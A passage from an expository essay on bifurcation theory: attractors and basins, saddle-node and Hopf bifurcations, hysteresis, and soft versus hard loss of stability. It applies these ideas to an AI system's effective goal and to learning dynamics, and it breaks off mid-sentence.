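# Bifurcations and tipping points: how a system's attractor can vanish or shift

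## Attractors, basins and effective goals

Bifurcation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes in a system's conditions can cause qualitative changes in its long-run behaviour. Henri Poincaré introduced the word "bifurcation" in 1885, and researchers now apply the theory to lasers, ecosystems, the climate and nerve cells. In a typical problem, a system has been settling reliably into a small set of states while a temperature, load or setting slowly increases. Researchers ask whether the system will keep settling into those states and, if not, whether it will leave them gradually or suddenly.

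One proposal applies this theory to artificial intelligence by treating a system's effective goal as the set of states it keeps reaching and returns to after a disturbance. If this is right, a system that loses such a set has lost its goal, and mathematicians worked out long ago how such sets can be lost. But the proposal needs some defence, as does any claim that a particular change is a loss of this kind.

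### A system with two targets

A dynamical system consists of a state, which evolves, and a rule, which fixes how it evolves. One of the simplest interesting rules governs a single number x:

dx/dt = x − x³

One can picture x as the position of a ball moving through thick syrup over a landscape of height V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The landscape has two valleys with a hump between them, and the ball's velocity equals the downhill slope. At x = 0.5 the velocity is +0.375, so the ball moves right, and at x = 1.5 it is −1.875, so the ball moves left. The velocity is zero only at x = −1, 0 and +1.

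Every positive starting point leads to +1 and every negative one to −1. Each of these two points is an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then do not leave. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it, so the basin of +1 is the positive numbers, the basin of −1 is the negative numbers, and the boundary between them is 0. A ball placed exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest nudge sends it toward +1 or −1.

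Substituting x = 1 + u, where u is a small disturbance, shows how quickly the state returns to +1. The rule becomes du/dt = −2u − 3u² − u³, and when u is small the last two terms are negligible, leaving du/dt = −2u. The number −2 is the eigenvalue at +1. The disturbance shrinks like e^(−2t), so the recovery rate is 2 and a small disturbance halves about every 0.35 units of time. If the ball is pushed from 1 to 1.1, this approximation puts it 0.0135 from the target one time unit later (the exact solution gives 0.0120). The target at −1 has the same recovery rate. At 0 the eigenvalue is +1, so small disturbances grow. In a system with many variables, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope and has several eigenvalues. The leading eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part, sets the recovery rate because its disturbance fades most slowly.

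A control parameter is a number in the rule that somebody holds fixed or changes slowly from outside. For example, adding a constant to the right-hand side of the two-well rule tilts the landscape, and that constant is a control parameter. Attractors and basins are defined for the frozen system, in which the parameter is held at its present value. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in long-run behaviour as the parameter passes a critical value. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a change as qualitative when no one-to-one matching of the trajectories before and after it preserves the direction of flow.

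The definition of "attractor" is not fully settled. In *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985), the mathematician John Milnor compared the existing definitions and found no agreement on which was best. His later lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), set three conditions for an attracting set: the rule maps the set onto itself, trajectories that start close to it stay close, and every trajectory that starts in some neighbourhood of it converges to it. In the two-well system, the point +1 meets these conditions, but so do the pair {−1, +1} and the whole interval from −1 to +1. The entry *Attractor* in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, requires an attractor to be a smallest unit, one that does not break up into attractors with separate basins, which leaves only +1 and −1.

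### From attractor to goal

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. In one example, the system is a team of builders together with their materials and the site. If someone knocks out a wall at night, the team rebuilds it the next day, so the system as a whole still moves towards a finished house. The definition excludes a table of moving billiard balls, because shifting one ball mid-roll changes where they all come to rest.

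Flint remarks that the concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors. The target set is the attractor, the broad region of starting points is its basin, and the persistence under perturbation is the recovery that an eigenvalue measures. We can therefore call an attractor an effective goal, meaning the target set that a system converges to and returns to after disturbance, whatever its designers intended or anyone has said it pursues. The evidence is that the system reaches the same place from many starting points and comes back to it when blocked or diverted, which is also how we could infer the goal of a stranger whose mind we could not read.

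Flint's opening example shows that the translation is useful. A short program finds the square root of two by gradient descent, moving its current estimate x a small step at a time down the slope of (x² − 2)². This gives the rule dx/dt = 8x − 4x³, which, with x measured in units of √2, is the two-well system run eight times as fast. The program's effective goal is therefore the positive root from only some of its possible states, although Flint takes the basin to be every number that the computer can represent. If the estimate is overwritten with −1 while the program runs, it goes to −1.414 instead of 1.414. If it is overwritten with 30, it overshoots on the next step, at the step size Flint uses, and then diverges.

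The broader claim can still hold if we count both roots as the target set. Flint allows this, since a ball in a valley with several low points also qualifies. On that coarser reading, switching from one root to the other leaves the goal unchanged, while on MathWorld's finer reading it replaces one goal with another. I think neither reading is wrong, but anyone who claims that a system "changed its goal" has to choose one.

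### Two objections

The first doubt about this step is that whether a system counts as a strong optimizer depends on how one defines the configuration space, meaning what one includes in the state. Adding dummy variables that the rule always drives to zero can make any system's basin as large as one likes while its target stays the same size, so even a trivial system would count as a strong optimizer.

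Padding a system with dummy variables makes useless any score that compares the size of the basin with the size of the target, but it affects the attractor much less. For example, if we add a dummy variable y with dy/dt = −10y to the two-well system, the targets become the points (+1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the boundary becomes the line x = 0. The eigenvalues at each target are −2 and −10, so the leading one is still −2. Any change in the rule that would have destroyed the target at +1 before the padding would still destroy it at the same parameter value.

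Leaving things out of the description, or drawing the system's boundary elsewhere, is more serious because it can change the effective goal. Flint denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because after a nudge it simply follows a new orbit. (The same essay later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop-shaped attractor, but the orbit cannot be one if neighbouring orbits do not converge on it.) If the system includes a thruster that corrects the orbit, the orbit becomes a target. If it excludes the thruster but includes drag from the upper atmosphere, the target is wreckage on the ground. This dependence is unavoidable. An effective goal belongs to a system under a stated description, so two people who disagree about the goal may only have drawn different boundaries.

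The other objection is that a marble in a bowl meets every part of the definition and so counts as having a goal, as long as there is friction. Without friction the marble would roll forever, and MathWorld notes that conservative systems have no attractors. A notion of goal that includes ordinary marbles may seem too broad to be useful.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, counts simple attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class among them, while conceding that the field has no accepted formal definition. Flint treats the difference between simple attractors and agents as one of degree. A marble rolling down a slope stops at a barrier, whereas a robot tasked with getting the marble to the bottom will lift it over. The robot system is also retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change to its memory can give it a different target,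 while no comparably small change does that to a bowl. A stricter critic would say that the marble doesn't learn, whereas an agent can reach its target in many environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

These replies mostly concede the point, but the concession matters little for the study of lost targets. The mathematics of a vanishing attractor is the same for a marble and a robot, so the loss of an attractor doesn't show that an agent reconsidered. Milnor met a version of this confusion among evolutionary biologists, who objected to the word "attractor" because it suggested to them a purpose steering evolution. He replied that in dynamics the word only describes where typical trajectories go.

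### Four ways to part from a target

A system that used to settle near +1 may have stopped doing so for at least four reasons, only one of which is a bifurcation. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish between tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the rate of change. The fourth possibility is smooth drift, which involves no tipping.

In drift, the target moves and the state moves with it. If x is replaced by x − λ on the right-hand side of the two-well rule and λ rises slowly from 0 to 5, the target moves from 1 to 6 and the boundary from 0 to 5, while the recovery rate stays at 2. There is no threshold along the way. x still moves away from 1, which is a loss for someone who wanted it to stay there, yet at every stage the system would pass a test that only checks whether it recovers from small pushes.

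A bifurcation removes the target or makes it unstable, which takes more than an arbitrarily small change in the rule. In the original two-well system, the flow points inward at both ends of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, with speeds of 0.375 and 1.875. Any continuous change to the rule that alters those speeds by less than 0.375 leaves the flow pointing inward, so some attracting set must remain inside the interval. Milnor's notes prove a general version: a small enough change in the rule cannot make a compact attracting set disappear or grow much larger, though it can make the set much smaller. A larger change, such as a steep enough tilt, can remove one of the two valleys. After that, a state pushed back to where the target used to be will not stay there.

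A shock changes the state but not the rule. If a kick moves the ball from +1 to 0.1, the ball returns to +1, but if the kick moves it to −0.1, it settles at −1. The recovery rate does not show how large a kick the ball can take and still return. In the rule dx/dt = x − x³/a², the targets are at +a and −a, and the recovery rate is 2 for every value of a, yet the kick needed to cross the boundary is one hundredth as large when a = 0.01 as when a = 1. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, by Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, argues that recovery rates in general are too local and proposes a measure based on the volume of the basin instead.

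Noise can have the same effect as a shock, because many small pushes can add up. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for how long this takes. If we add random noise of strength ε to the two-well system's rule (a term √(2ε) dW, where W is Brownian motion), the average time to get from one valley to the other is about 4.44 × e^(1/(4ε)). The 1/4 is the height of the hump above the valley floor, and the factor 4.44 comes from the curvatures at the floor and the top. At ε = 0.05, the ball typically wobbles about 0.16 either side of +1 and waits about 660 time units on average before it crosses. Halving ε raises the average wait to about 98,000. The formula holds for weak noise, and in that limit the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a ball that has already stayed for 600 units is no closer to leaving than one that has just arrived. The recovery rate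 of the frozen system doesn't fall before a crossing either. Under noise, an effective goal therefore holds only over some stretch of time. Flint suggests adding such a time horizon to the definition for a related reason, which is that every real system eventually runs down.

In the remaining case, the attractor still exists and is stable, but it moves too fast for the state to keep up, and the basin boundary overtakes the state. Ashwin and colleagues call this R-tipping, for rate, and add that a real event may combine several of these mechanisms.

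To sort an event into one of the four, we also have to decide what is state and what is parameter. Suppose someone flips a sign in the robot's code so that it now carries the marble to the highest point. Flint treats the code as part of the physical state, so the flip is a shock that moves the whole system into a different basin. An engineer who counts only the marble's position as state would say the flip changed the rule, so the bottom of the valley is no longer an attractor. In the simplest model, dx/dt = −kx, the target at x = 0 loses stability as k goes from positive to negative. Both descriptions are correct, but only the engineer's contains a bifurcation.

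## The saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable target vanishes

A steep enough tilt removes one of the two valleys in the two-well system. As the tilt increases, the target in that valley and the boundary of its basin move towards each other, and when they meet, both disappear. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, or a fold, and it is the usual way for a resting target to vanish.

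### The collision in its simplest form

The shortest rule that contains such a collision has one state variable x and one control parameter m:

dx/dt = m − x²

When m is positive, the velocity is zero at x = +√m and x = −√m. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x, so the eigenvalue is −2√m at the upper point and +2√m at the lower point. The upper point is therefore a stable target with recovery rate 2√m, and the lower point is the boundary of its basin. At m = 1, the target is at 1, the boundary is at −1, and the recovery rate is 2. At m = 0.01, the target is at 0.1, the boundary is at −0.1, and the recovery rate has fallen to 0.2. At m = 0, the only equilibrium is x = 0. States above it move toward it, and states below it move away. When m is negative, the velocity is negative everywhere, so x decreases from every starting point.

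The name comes from systems with two variables. If we add the dummy variable from the previous section, with dy/dt = −10y, the target becomes a node because both its eigenvalues are negative. The boundary point becomes a saddle because it attracts in the y direction and repels in the x direction.

Near a collision, almost any smooth rule reduces to dx/dt = m − x². Rosales (2004) shows why in *Bifurcations* by expanding a general rule dx/dt = f(x, m) in powers of x and m around the point of collision, which he places at x = 0 and m = 0. The constant term is zero because the point is an equilibrium, and the term in x is zero because the eigenvalue there is zero. The largest remaining terms are normally a multiple of m and a multiple of x², which rescaling turns into m − x². When |x| is below ε and |m| is below ε², these two terms have size ε² and the discarded terms have size ε³ or less. With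 ε = 0.1, the sizes are about 0.01 and 0.001. Rosales also proves that smoothly changing coordinates and rescaling time absorbs the discarded terms completely, so m − x² is the normal form of the saddle-node bifurcation.

The normal form describes the system only near the collision. For negative m, it sends the state to minus infinity in a finite time, which no real system does. We need the whole rule to find where the state actually goes.

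### The tilted two-well system

Adding a constant h to the two-well rule gives

dx/dt = h + x − x³

At h = 0 the targets are at +1 and −1, as before. A negative h tilts the landscape to the left. The equilibria satisfy h = x³ − x, and the upper target meets the boundary when the slope 1 − 3x² reaches zero, at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 and h ≈ −0.385. The table shows a system that starts at +1 while h falls slowly.

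| h | Upper target | Basin boundary | Recovery rate | Shift of target per unit of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| −0.2 | 0.879 | 0.209 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| −0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| −0.384 | 0.600 | 0.554 | 0.08 | 12.5 |

For most of the decrease in h, an observer would see only smooth drift. At h = −0.3 the state has moved about a fifth of the way to zero and still recovers from small pushes. Just below h = −0.385 the upper target no longer exists, and the only equilibrium left is near −1.155. The state drops about 1.73 to reach it, after a change in h too small to notice.

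Near the collision, the rule reduces to the normal form. If we write h = −0.385 + δ and x = 0.577 + y, the rule becomes dy/dt = δ − 1.73y² − y³, and the last term is negligible when y is small.

A noisy system is likely to leave the upper target well before that target vanishes. The hump that keeps the ball there is 0.25 high at h = 0 but only about 0.025 high at h = −0.3. Noise of strength 0.05 rarely carries the ball over the hump at h = 0, but at h = −0.3 the noise strength is twice the hump's height.

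### Hysteresis

Suppose an operator notices the drop and raises h back to −0.38. The upper target exists again, but the state stays near −1.15 because it is in the lower target's basin. At h = 0, the rule is the same as it was at the start, but the state is at −1, in the other valley. The state jumps up to +1.155 only when h reaches +0.385, where the lower target collides with the boundary at x = −0.577.

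Returning the parameter to the point of the jump does not bring the old state back, an effect called hysteresis. Between −0.385 and +0.385 both targets exist, and which one the system occupies depends on its history, so it cannot be inferred from the current value of h alone. To restore the old target, the operator must either move h back 0.77 past the jump point or leave h alone and push the state across the boundary between the targets, which at h = 0 requires a push of slightly more than 1.

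Whether a saddle-node bifurcation produces hysteresis depends on what else the system contains. Hunter's *Introduction to Dynamical Systems* (2011) gives the example of a heavily damped pendulum under a constant turning force m. Its angle x from the vertical obeys dx/dt = m − sin x in suitable units. The pendulum rests at 30° when m = 0.5 and at about 64° when m = 0.9. At m = 1 the resting angle reaches 90° and meets the unstable equilibrium, which has moved down from the top. Beyond that, the pendulum turns without stopping. If m then falls below 1, the resting angle reappears and the pendulum settles there on its next approach. There is no hysteresis because the pendulum has no other stable target at the lower force.

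It also matters which settings the operator can change, because changing a second parameter can move the folds or remove them. In the rule dx/dt = h + mx − x³, m controls the depth of the two wells, and Hunter finds that the folds lie on the curve 27h² = 4m³. The system has two targets where 27h² is less than 4m³ and one elsewhere. The folds are at h = ±0.385 when m = 1 and at h = ±0.136 when m = 0.5, and there are none when m is negative.

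An operator who can adjust both h and m can move the state from +1 to −1 without a jump. Raising h to 0.2 moves the occupied target to 1.09, and lowering m to −1 then brings it down to 0.19. Lowering h to −0.2 moves it through zero to −0.19. When the operator restores m to 1 and then h to 0, the state ends at −1. The occupied target remained stable throughout, though the other target vanished and later another one appeared. If +1 and −1 count as different goals, the system has changed goals entirely by drift. Whether the state jumps therefore depends on the route through the parameters as well as on the two endpoints.

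### Why the target speeds up before it vanishes

The last column of the table follows from the implicit function theorem, a standard result about when an equation fixes one variable as a smooth function of another. Let x̄(m) be the position of a target of the rule dx/dt = f(x, m), so that f(x̄(m), m) = 0 for every m. Differentiating with respect to m gives

f_x · dx̄/dm + f_m = 0, and so dx̄/dm = −f_m / f_x

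where f_x and f_m are the slopes of f in x and in m. The theorem requires that f_x be different from zero. Where it is, there is exactly one equilibrium nearby for each nearby m, and it moves smoothly.

At a stable target, −f_x is the recovery rate, so the target's shift per unit of parameter is the parameter's direct effect on the rate of change, |f_m|, divided by the recovery rate. As the recovery rate falls to zero, the same small change in the parameter moves the target further. In the tilted system f_m is always 1, so each entry in the last column is one divided by the recovery rate. The first 0.3 of tilt moves the target by 0.214, and the remaining 0.085 moves it by another 0.209.

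An observer who records the resting state and the parameter can see the shifts grow, which gives a warning without the need to push the state and time its return. In a system with many variables, the shift grows mainly along the direction in which the system recovers most slowly, so a measurement that misses this direction may show very little.

The sign can also appear when the target does not vanish. Hunter considers the rule dx/dt = m − x³, which has one target, at the cube root of m. As m falls through zero, the target passes x = 0 infinitely fast and its recovery rate touches zero, but it continues to exist and attract every state. The x² term is missing as well, so there is no second equilibrium for the target to collide with. This coincidence is unusual, but a system that comes near it will show accelerating shifts and still keep its target.

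### Codimension and the two generic routes

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of parameters that must be tuned independently for it to occur. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, defines it by robustness, so that a codimension-n bifurcation can survive small perturbations in systems with n parameters but not in systems with only n − 1. Kuznetsov, in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory*, introduces it as the number of conditions that define the bifurcation. The saddle-node has codimension one because the only condition on the equilibrium is that an eigenvalue be zero, and varying one parameter can meet it.

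If each possible system is a point in a room, the systems that have an equilibrium with a zero eigenvalue form a wall across it. Changing one parameter moves a system along a path through the room. If that path crosses the wall, a slightly different path also crosses it, at a slightly different place. Systems at a codimension-two bifurcation form something more like a thin wire, which a path will almost always miss unless someone aims for it.

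For example, adding 0.1x to the normal form gives m + 0.1x − x², which equals (m + 0.0025) − (x − 0.05)², so the collision still happens, but at m = −0.0025 instead of 0. Rosales proves the general case by treating f = 0 and f_x = 0 as two equations for the two unknowns x and m, and applying the implicit function theorem. This robustness applies to the collision that occurs as m varies, not to a system held exactly at the collision. An arbitrarily small change can leave such a system with no equilibrium at all, according to the entry *Saddle node* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

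Behaviour is generic if small perturbations do not remove it. In a generic flow (a smooth system in continuous time) with one parameter, an equilibrium can lose its stability in only two ways. Either a single real eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes reaches zero, or one pair of complex eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, so the loss begins when some real part reaches zero. The matrix contains only real numbers, so its complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, with the same real part. For two of these events to happen at the same parameter value would be a second coincidence, which varying one parameter cannot be expected to produce.

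When a real eigenvalue reaches zero, the other directions still recover quickly, and Crawford shows that the local analysis reduces to a rule in one variable. Without further constraints, that rule has the saddle-node form. This holds for two variables or two million. When a complex pair crosses the axis, no eigenvalue is zero, so by the implicit function theorem the equilibrium survives. It becomes unstable, and the system begins to oscillate. This is the Hopf bifurcation. (Systems that move in discrete steps have a further route called period doubling.)

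If a state only moves downhill on a fixed smooth landscape, its matrix of slopes is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. This rules out Hopf bifurcations and leaves the saddle-node as the generic way to lose a target. Training by gradient descent behaves this way in the idealised limit of very small steps on the full loss.

### Bifurcations that need a constraint

Textbooks usually present two other bifurcations beside the saddle-node, and both involve a real eigenvalue passing through zero. The transcritical bifurcation has the normal form

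dx/dt = mx − x²

with equilibria at x = 0 and x = m. Their eigenvalues are m and −m. When m is positive, the target is at m and the point 0 is unstable. As m falls through zero the two equilibria cross and exchange stability, and afterwards the target is at 0.

In a population, for example, x is the size and m is the growth rate when the population is small. Zero is an equilibrium for every m, because without parents there are no births. If m falls slowly from 1 to −1, the population declines to zero without jumping. The decline does not get steeper as m falls, unlike the decline on the approach to a fold.

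The extra constraint is that zero is always an equilibrium. This forces f_m to be zero at the crossing, whereas a saddle-node requires f_m to be nonzero. Hunter removes the constraint by adding a constant h, which gives dx/dt = h + mx − x². The equilibria are now at (m ± √(m² + 4h))/2.

If a harvest removes 0.01 per unit of time, so that h = −0.01, the population at m = 1 is 0.99, almost the same as without the harvest. As m falls, the stable target vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation at m = 0.2, where the population is still 0.1, and the harvest then drives the population to zero. If immigration instead adds 0.01 per unit of time, there is no bifurcation, and the population is 0.1 at m = 0 and about 0.01 at m = −1. The harvest thus turns a smooth decline to zero into a collapse, while immigration turns it into a decline with no threshold. The effect is large relative to the perturbation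 because the folds lie at m = ±2√(−h), so making the harvest a hundred times smaller moves them only ten times closer to zero.

The pitchfork bifurcation, dx/dt = mx − x³, needs a symmetry between x and −x, which removes both the constant term and the x² term. Adding a constant term h = 0.01 breaks this symmetry, so that one target continues without any bifurcation as m increases and the other appears at a separate saddle-node near m = 0.088. Without an enforced constraint, a bifurcation that looks transcritical or pitchfork-like at low resolution is probably a saddle-node or a near miss in which no bifurcation occurs.

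### What "generic" does not promise

A generic result holds for typical members of a class of systems, so it depends on which class is chosen. Rosales stresses that whether a system is structurally stable, meaning that small perturbations don't change its qualitative behaviour, depends on which perturbations are allowed. For example, the transcritical bifurcation is robust among systems that must keep an equilibrium at zero. Crawford likewise excludes most systems with symmetry, and those that conserve energy, before giving his list.

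Engineers impose such constraints on purpose. A controller that does nothing when the error is zero guarantees an equilibrium there, and a machine with identical left and right halves has a symmetry. Manufacturing faults break the symmetry slightly, but software can keep it exact.

Trained networks can be even less generic than this. The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab and is trained to multiply by 1. With loss ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent in small steps follows da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab). Every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The eigenvalues are 0 and −2 at (1, 1), and 0 and −4.25 at (2, 0.5). In a generic system, a zero eigenvalue would indicate a bifurcation. Here, every solution has a zero eigenvalue because multiplying a and dividing b by the same nonzero number leaves the network's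 output unchanged, and no target is about to vanish. Counting zero eigenvalues in such a system without first excluding the directions that leave its behaviour unchanged would give a false alarm at every solution.

Real designs also break the assumption of smoothness. Switches, safety limits and the function max(0, x), which many neural networks contain, all have corners. When m is positive, the rule dx/dt = m − |x| has a target at m and a boundary at −m, and they collide and vanish at m = 0, much as in the normal form. But the recovery rate is 1 for every positive m, and the target moves one unit per unit of m, so the target vanishes without the slower recovery or faster shift that a smooth fold would have shown.

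A generic event is also not necessarily a frequent one. The list of routes applies once an equilibrium loses its stability, and it does not give the probability that a parameter will ever go that far. Coincidences that are rare among arbitrary systems may also be common among optimised ones. If a designer trims every part of a structure until it is only just strong enough, several failure loads end up at the same value. This is the sort of codimension-two event that an untuned path would miss. Whether training does something similar to the targets of a learned system is an empirical question.

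## Hopf bifurcations and the difference between soft and hard loss

Unlike a saddle-node, a Hopf bifurcation leaves the equilibrium in place, and the system begins to oscillate around it. The oscillation may start small and grow gradually, or the system may jump to a large one. The recovery rate does not indicate which will happen.

### From a spiral to a cycle

Oscillation of this kind needs at least two variables. A standard example is

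dx/dt = mx − y − x(x² + y²)

dy/dt = x + my − y(x² + y²)

where m is the control parameter. The origin is an equilibrium for every m, and its eigenvalues are m + i and m − i. The real part m sets how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks. The imaginary part sets how fast it turns around the origin, here once every 6.28 units of time. When m is negative, the state spirals inwards. At m = −0.1 each turn leaves it at about 53% of its previous distance, and at m = −0.01 at about 94%, so an observer would see the system ring for longer after each push.

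The turning has no effect on the distance r from the origin. Since r² = x² + y², we have r dr/dt = x dx/dt + y dy/dt, and the two xy terms cancel, which leaves the amplitude equation

dr/dt = mr − r³

For positive m, the distance r from the origin grows when it is below √m and shrinks when it is above √m. Every state except the origin therefore settles on a limit cycle, a circle of radius √m. The radius is 0.1 at m = 0.01 and 0.2 at m = 0.04. If m falls back to zero, the circle shrinks to the origin, with no hysteresis.

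This is a soft loss because the system stays near the old target at first. The swing still grows quickly with m, because the square root is steepest at zero. Raising m just 0.01 beyond the critical value produces a swing of 0.1. These radii assume that m stays fixed while the system settles. If m drifts slowly upwards, the visible departure comes later. *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations* (Neishtadt, 2026) analyses this delay.

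### The first Lyapunov coefficient

At m = 0 the linear terms only rotate the state, so the next terms decide whether it moves in or out. Near almost any Hopf bifurcation, a change of coordinates turns the rule for the distance into

dr/dt = βr + l₁r³

where β is the real part of the critical eigenvalues and l₁ is the first Lyapunov coefficient. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Hopf bifurcation* gives two conditions for this reduction: l₁ must not be zero, and β must pass through zero at a nonzero speed.

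If l₁ is negative, the cubic term pulls the state inwards, and a small stable cycle surrounds the equilibrium once β is positive. This is the supercritical case, as in the example above, where l₁ = −1. In the subcritical case, l₁ is positive and the cubic term pushes the state outwards. An unstable cycle surrounds the equilibrium while β is still negative, and there is no small stable cycle when β becomes positive.

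Kuznetsov (2010), in *Bifurcation Phenomena*, shows how to compute the coefficient. At the critical parameter value, one combines the two variables into a complex number z = x + iy and writes the rule as

dz/dt = iωz + ½g₂₀z² + g₁₁zz̄ + ½g₀₂z̄² + ½g₂₁z²z̄ + …

where z̄ = x − iy and ω is the speed of rotation. Then l₁ = Re(i g₂₀g₁₁ + ωg₂₁)/(2ω²), where Re means the real part. His example is the rule dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x + αy + x² + xy + y², for which l₁ = ¼ at α = 0. The rule has no cubic terms, so the coefficient comes entirely from products of quadratic ones. Changing +xy to −xy would make it −¼ and turn a hard loss into a soft one, without altering the eigenvalues at all.

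Engineers have long been able to find the crossing itself. The 2011 review *Self-oscillation* notes that the physics is the same as in the older Routh–Hurwitz analysis, which uses only the linear coefficients to check whether every eigenvalue has a negative real part. But the linear coefficients don't determine l₁, so a system can pass this test and still be close to a hard loss.

### A basin that shrinks first

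With l₁ positive, the cubic equation has nothing to stop the growth. Adding a fifth-power term supplies a limit:

dr/dt = mr + r³ − r⁵

For m below −¼, every state returns to the origin. At m = −¼, two cycles appear together at r ≈ 0.71, one stable and one unstable, in a saddle-node bifurcation of cycles. As m rises, the stable cycle grows towards r = 1 and the unstable one shrinks towards the origin. The unstable cycle bounds the origin's basin.

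| m | Recovery rate at the origin | Radius of its basin | Radius of the large cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.30 | unlimited | none |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

At m = 0 the unstable cycle shrinks to the origin, and the origin's basin of attraction vanishes. A state at r = 0.1 moves away slowly at first, taking about 38 units of time to reach 0.2 but only another 14 to reach 0.9. Lowering m slightly below zero doesn't return the state to the origin, because the large cycle survives until m falls to −¼. There it collides with the unstable cycle, both disappear, and the state returns to the origin.

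A moderate disturbance can end the old behaviour well before m = 0. A push to r = 0.3 is harmless at m = −0.1, but at m = −0.05 it sends the system to the large cycle, even though the origin is still stable against small pushes. Similarly, Arnol'd (1983) notes that a smooth flow can become turbulent without losing its stability if its basin shrinks as the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow, increases.

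At each negative m, the two amplitude equations have the same recovery rate after small pushes, so only larger pushes can reveal the difference before the bifurcation. At m = −0.05 and r = 0.2, the linear term alone would shrink the distance from equilibrium at an initial rate of 0.010. With the nonlinear terms included, the rate is 0.018 in the supercritical system and 0.0023 in the subcritical one. Recovery that becomes disproportionately slow as the pushes get larger is therefore evidence of a nearby boundary, but testing a real system this way risks pushing it across that boundary.

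### Safe and dangerous boundaries

According to *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019), Poincaré studied the Hopf bifurcation in the late nineteenth century. Ginoux's *Self-excited oscillations* (2012) describes a short 1929 note in which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Andronov linked the self-sustained oscillations of physical devices to Poincaré's limit cycles. Arnol'd traces the treatment of the bifurcation in two variables to a 1937 textbook by Andronov and Khaikin. He credits Eberhard Hopf, after whom alone the bifurcation is named in the West, with extending the treatment to any number of variables in 1942.

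Andronov's school also studied what happens after the crossing. In *Theory of Bifurcations of Dynamic Systems on a Plane*, Andronov, Leontovich and colleagues (1971) call the coefficient that decides the outcome the first focal value. Nikolai Bautin, also of this school, divided stability boundaries into safe and dangerous ones. A boundary is safe if the equilibrium still attracts nearby states at the critical parameter value, and dangerous if it doesn't. The boundary in the supercritical example is safe. At m = 0 its amplitude equation is dr/dt = −r³, so a disturbance of 0.1 still decays, though it takes 150 units of time to halve.

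"Soft" and "hard" make the same distinction as Bautin's "safe" and "dangerous", but describe what an observer sees after stability is lost. Both pairs of terms are still in use. *Dynamical phenomena connected with stability loss of equilibria and periodic trajectories* (Neishtadt and Treschev, 2021) uses "soft" and "hard", while *Safe and Dangerous Bifurcation Points in Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (Mustafina, 2024) uses Bautin's terms. A saddle-node is always dangerous by Bautin's criterion, because at the moment of collision the states on one side of the equilibrium already move away from it. The supercritical Hopf bifurcation is the only soft one among the generic ways for an equilibrium to lose stability in continuous time.

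A small change in another parameter can switch the loss between hard and soft. In a predator-prey model, *Spatio-temporal dynamics in a diffusive Bazykin model* (2023) reports l₁ = 0.0085 (hard loss) when a parameter f is 1.05 and l₁ = −0.043 (soft loss) when f is 1.06. This change of less than 1% in f moves the critical value of the parameter that causes the loss only from 5.88 to 5.82. The switch occurs where l₁ is zero, at a codimension-two bifurcation called a Bautin bifurcation. *Widespread neuronal chaos induced by slow oscillating currents* (2024) reports one in a model of nerve-cell activity.

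A hard loss near such a point may still be mild. If the cubic term in the subcritical example is ar³ instead of r³, the state jumps to r = √a and returns when m falls below −a²/4. With a = 0.1, the jump is about 0.32 and the return comes at m = −0.0025. A hard loss always involves a jump, but the size of the jump depends on terms beyond l₁.

### Which learning rules can oscillate

The symmetric matrix of slopes that rules out a Hopf bifurcation in idealised gradient descent comes from the learner's following a single fixed loss L. With two weights, both off-diagonal entries are −∂²L/∂w₁∂w₂, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. If we call the diagonal entries −a and −c and the off-diagonal ones −b, the eigenvalues are

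−(a + c)/2 ± √((a − c)²/4 + b²)

The quantity under the root is a sum of squares, so the eigenvalues are real, and the same holds for any symmetric matrix. Larger cycles are impossible too. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, and a state that came back to its starting point would have to regain the loss it had shed. (Descent in finite steps can oscillate by period doubling, which has soft and hard forms of its own.)

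Momentum can make the eigenvalues complex, but it does not cause a Hopf bifurcation by itself. A learner near a minimum that obeys d²x/dt² = −γ dx/dt − kx, where γ is friction and k is the curvature of the loss, may overshoot and oscillate, but the oscillations die out as long as γ and k are positive. If the pull −kx instead depends on where the learner was a time τ ago, it adds energy to each swing and can keep the oscillations going. With γ = 0.1 and k = 1, the complex pair crosses the imaginary axis at τ ≈ 0.10. Training spread over many machines can introduce such a delay when one machine computes a gradient from weights that others have since updated.

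The shape of the loss function helps determine whether the loss of stability is soft or hard. If the slope levels off away from the minimum, large swings get less energy from the delay and the oscillation settles at a finite size, so the loss of stability is soft. If the slope steepens faster than that of a parabola, large swings get more energy and the loss of stability is hard.

Several learners with different losses need neither momentum nor delay. The two-variable rule at the start is an example. Suppose one learner controls x and another controls y, and each follows the slope of its own loss:

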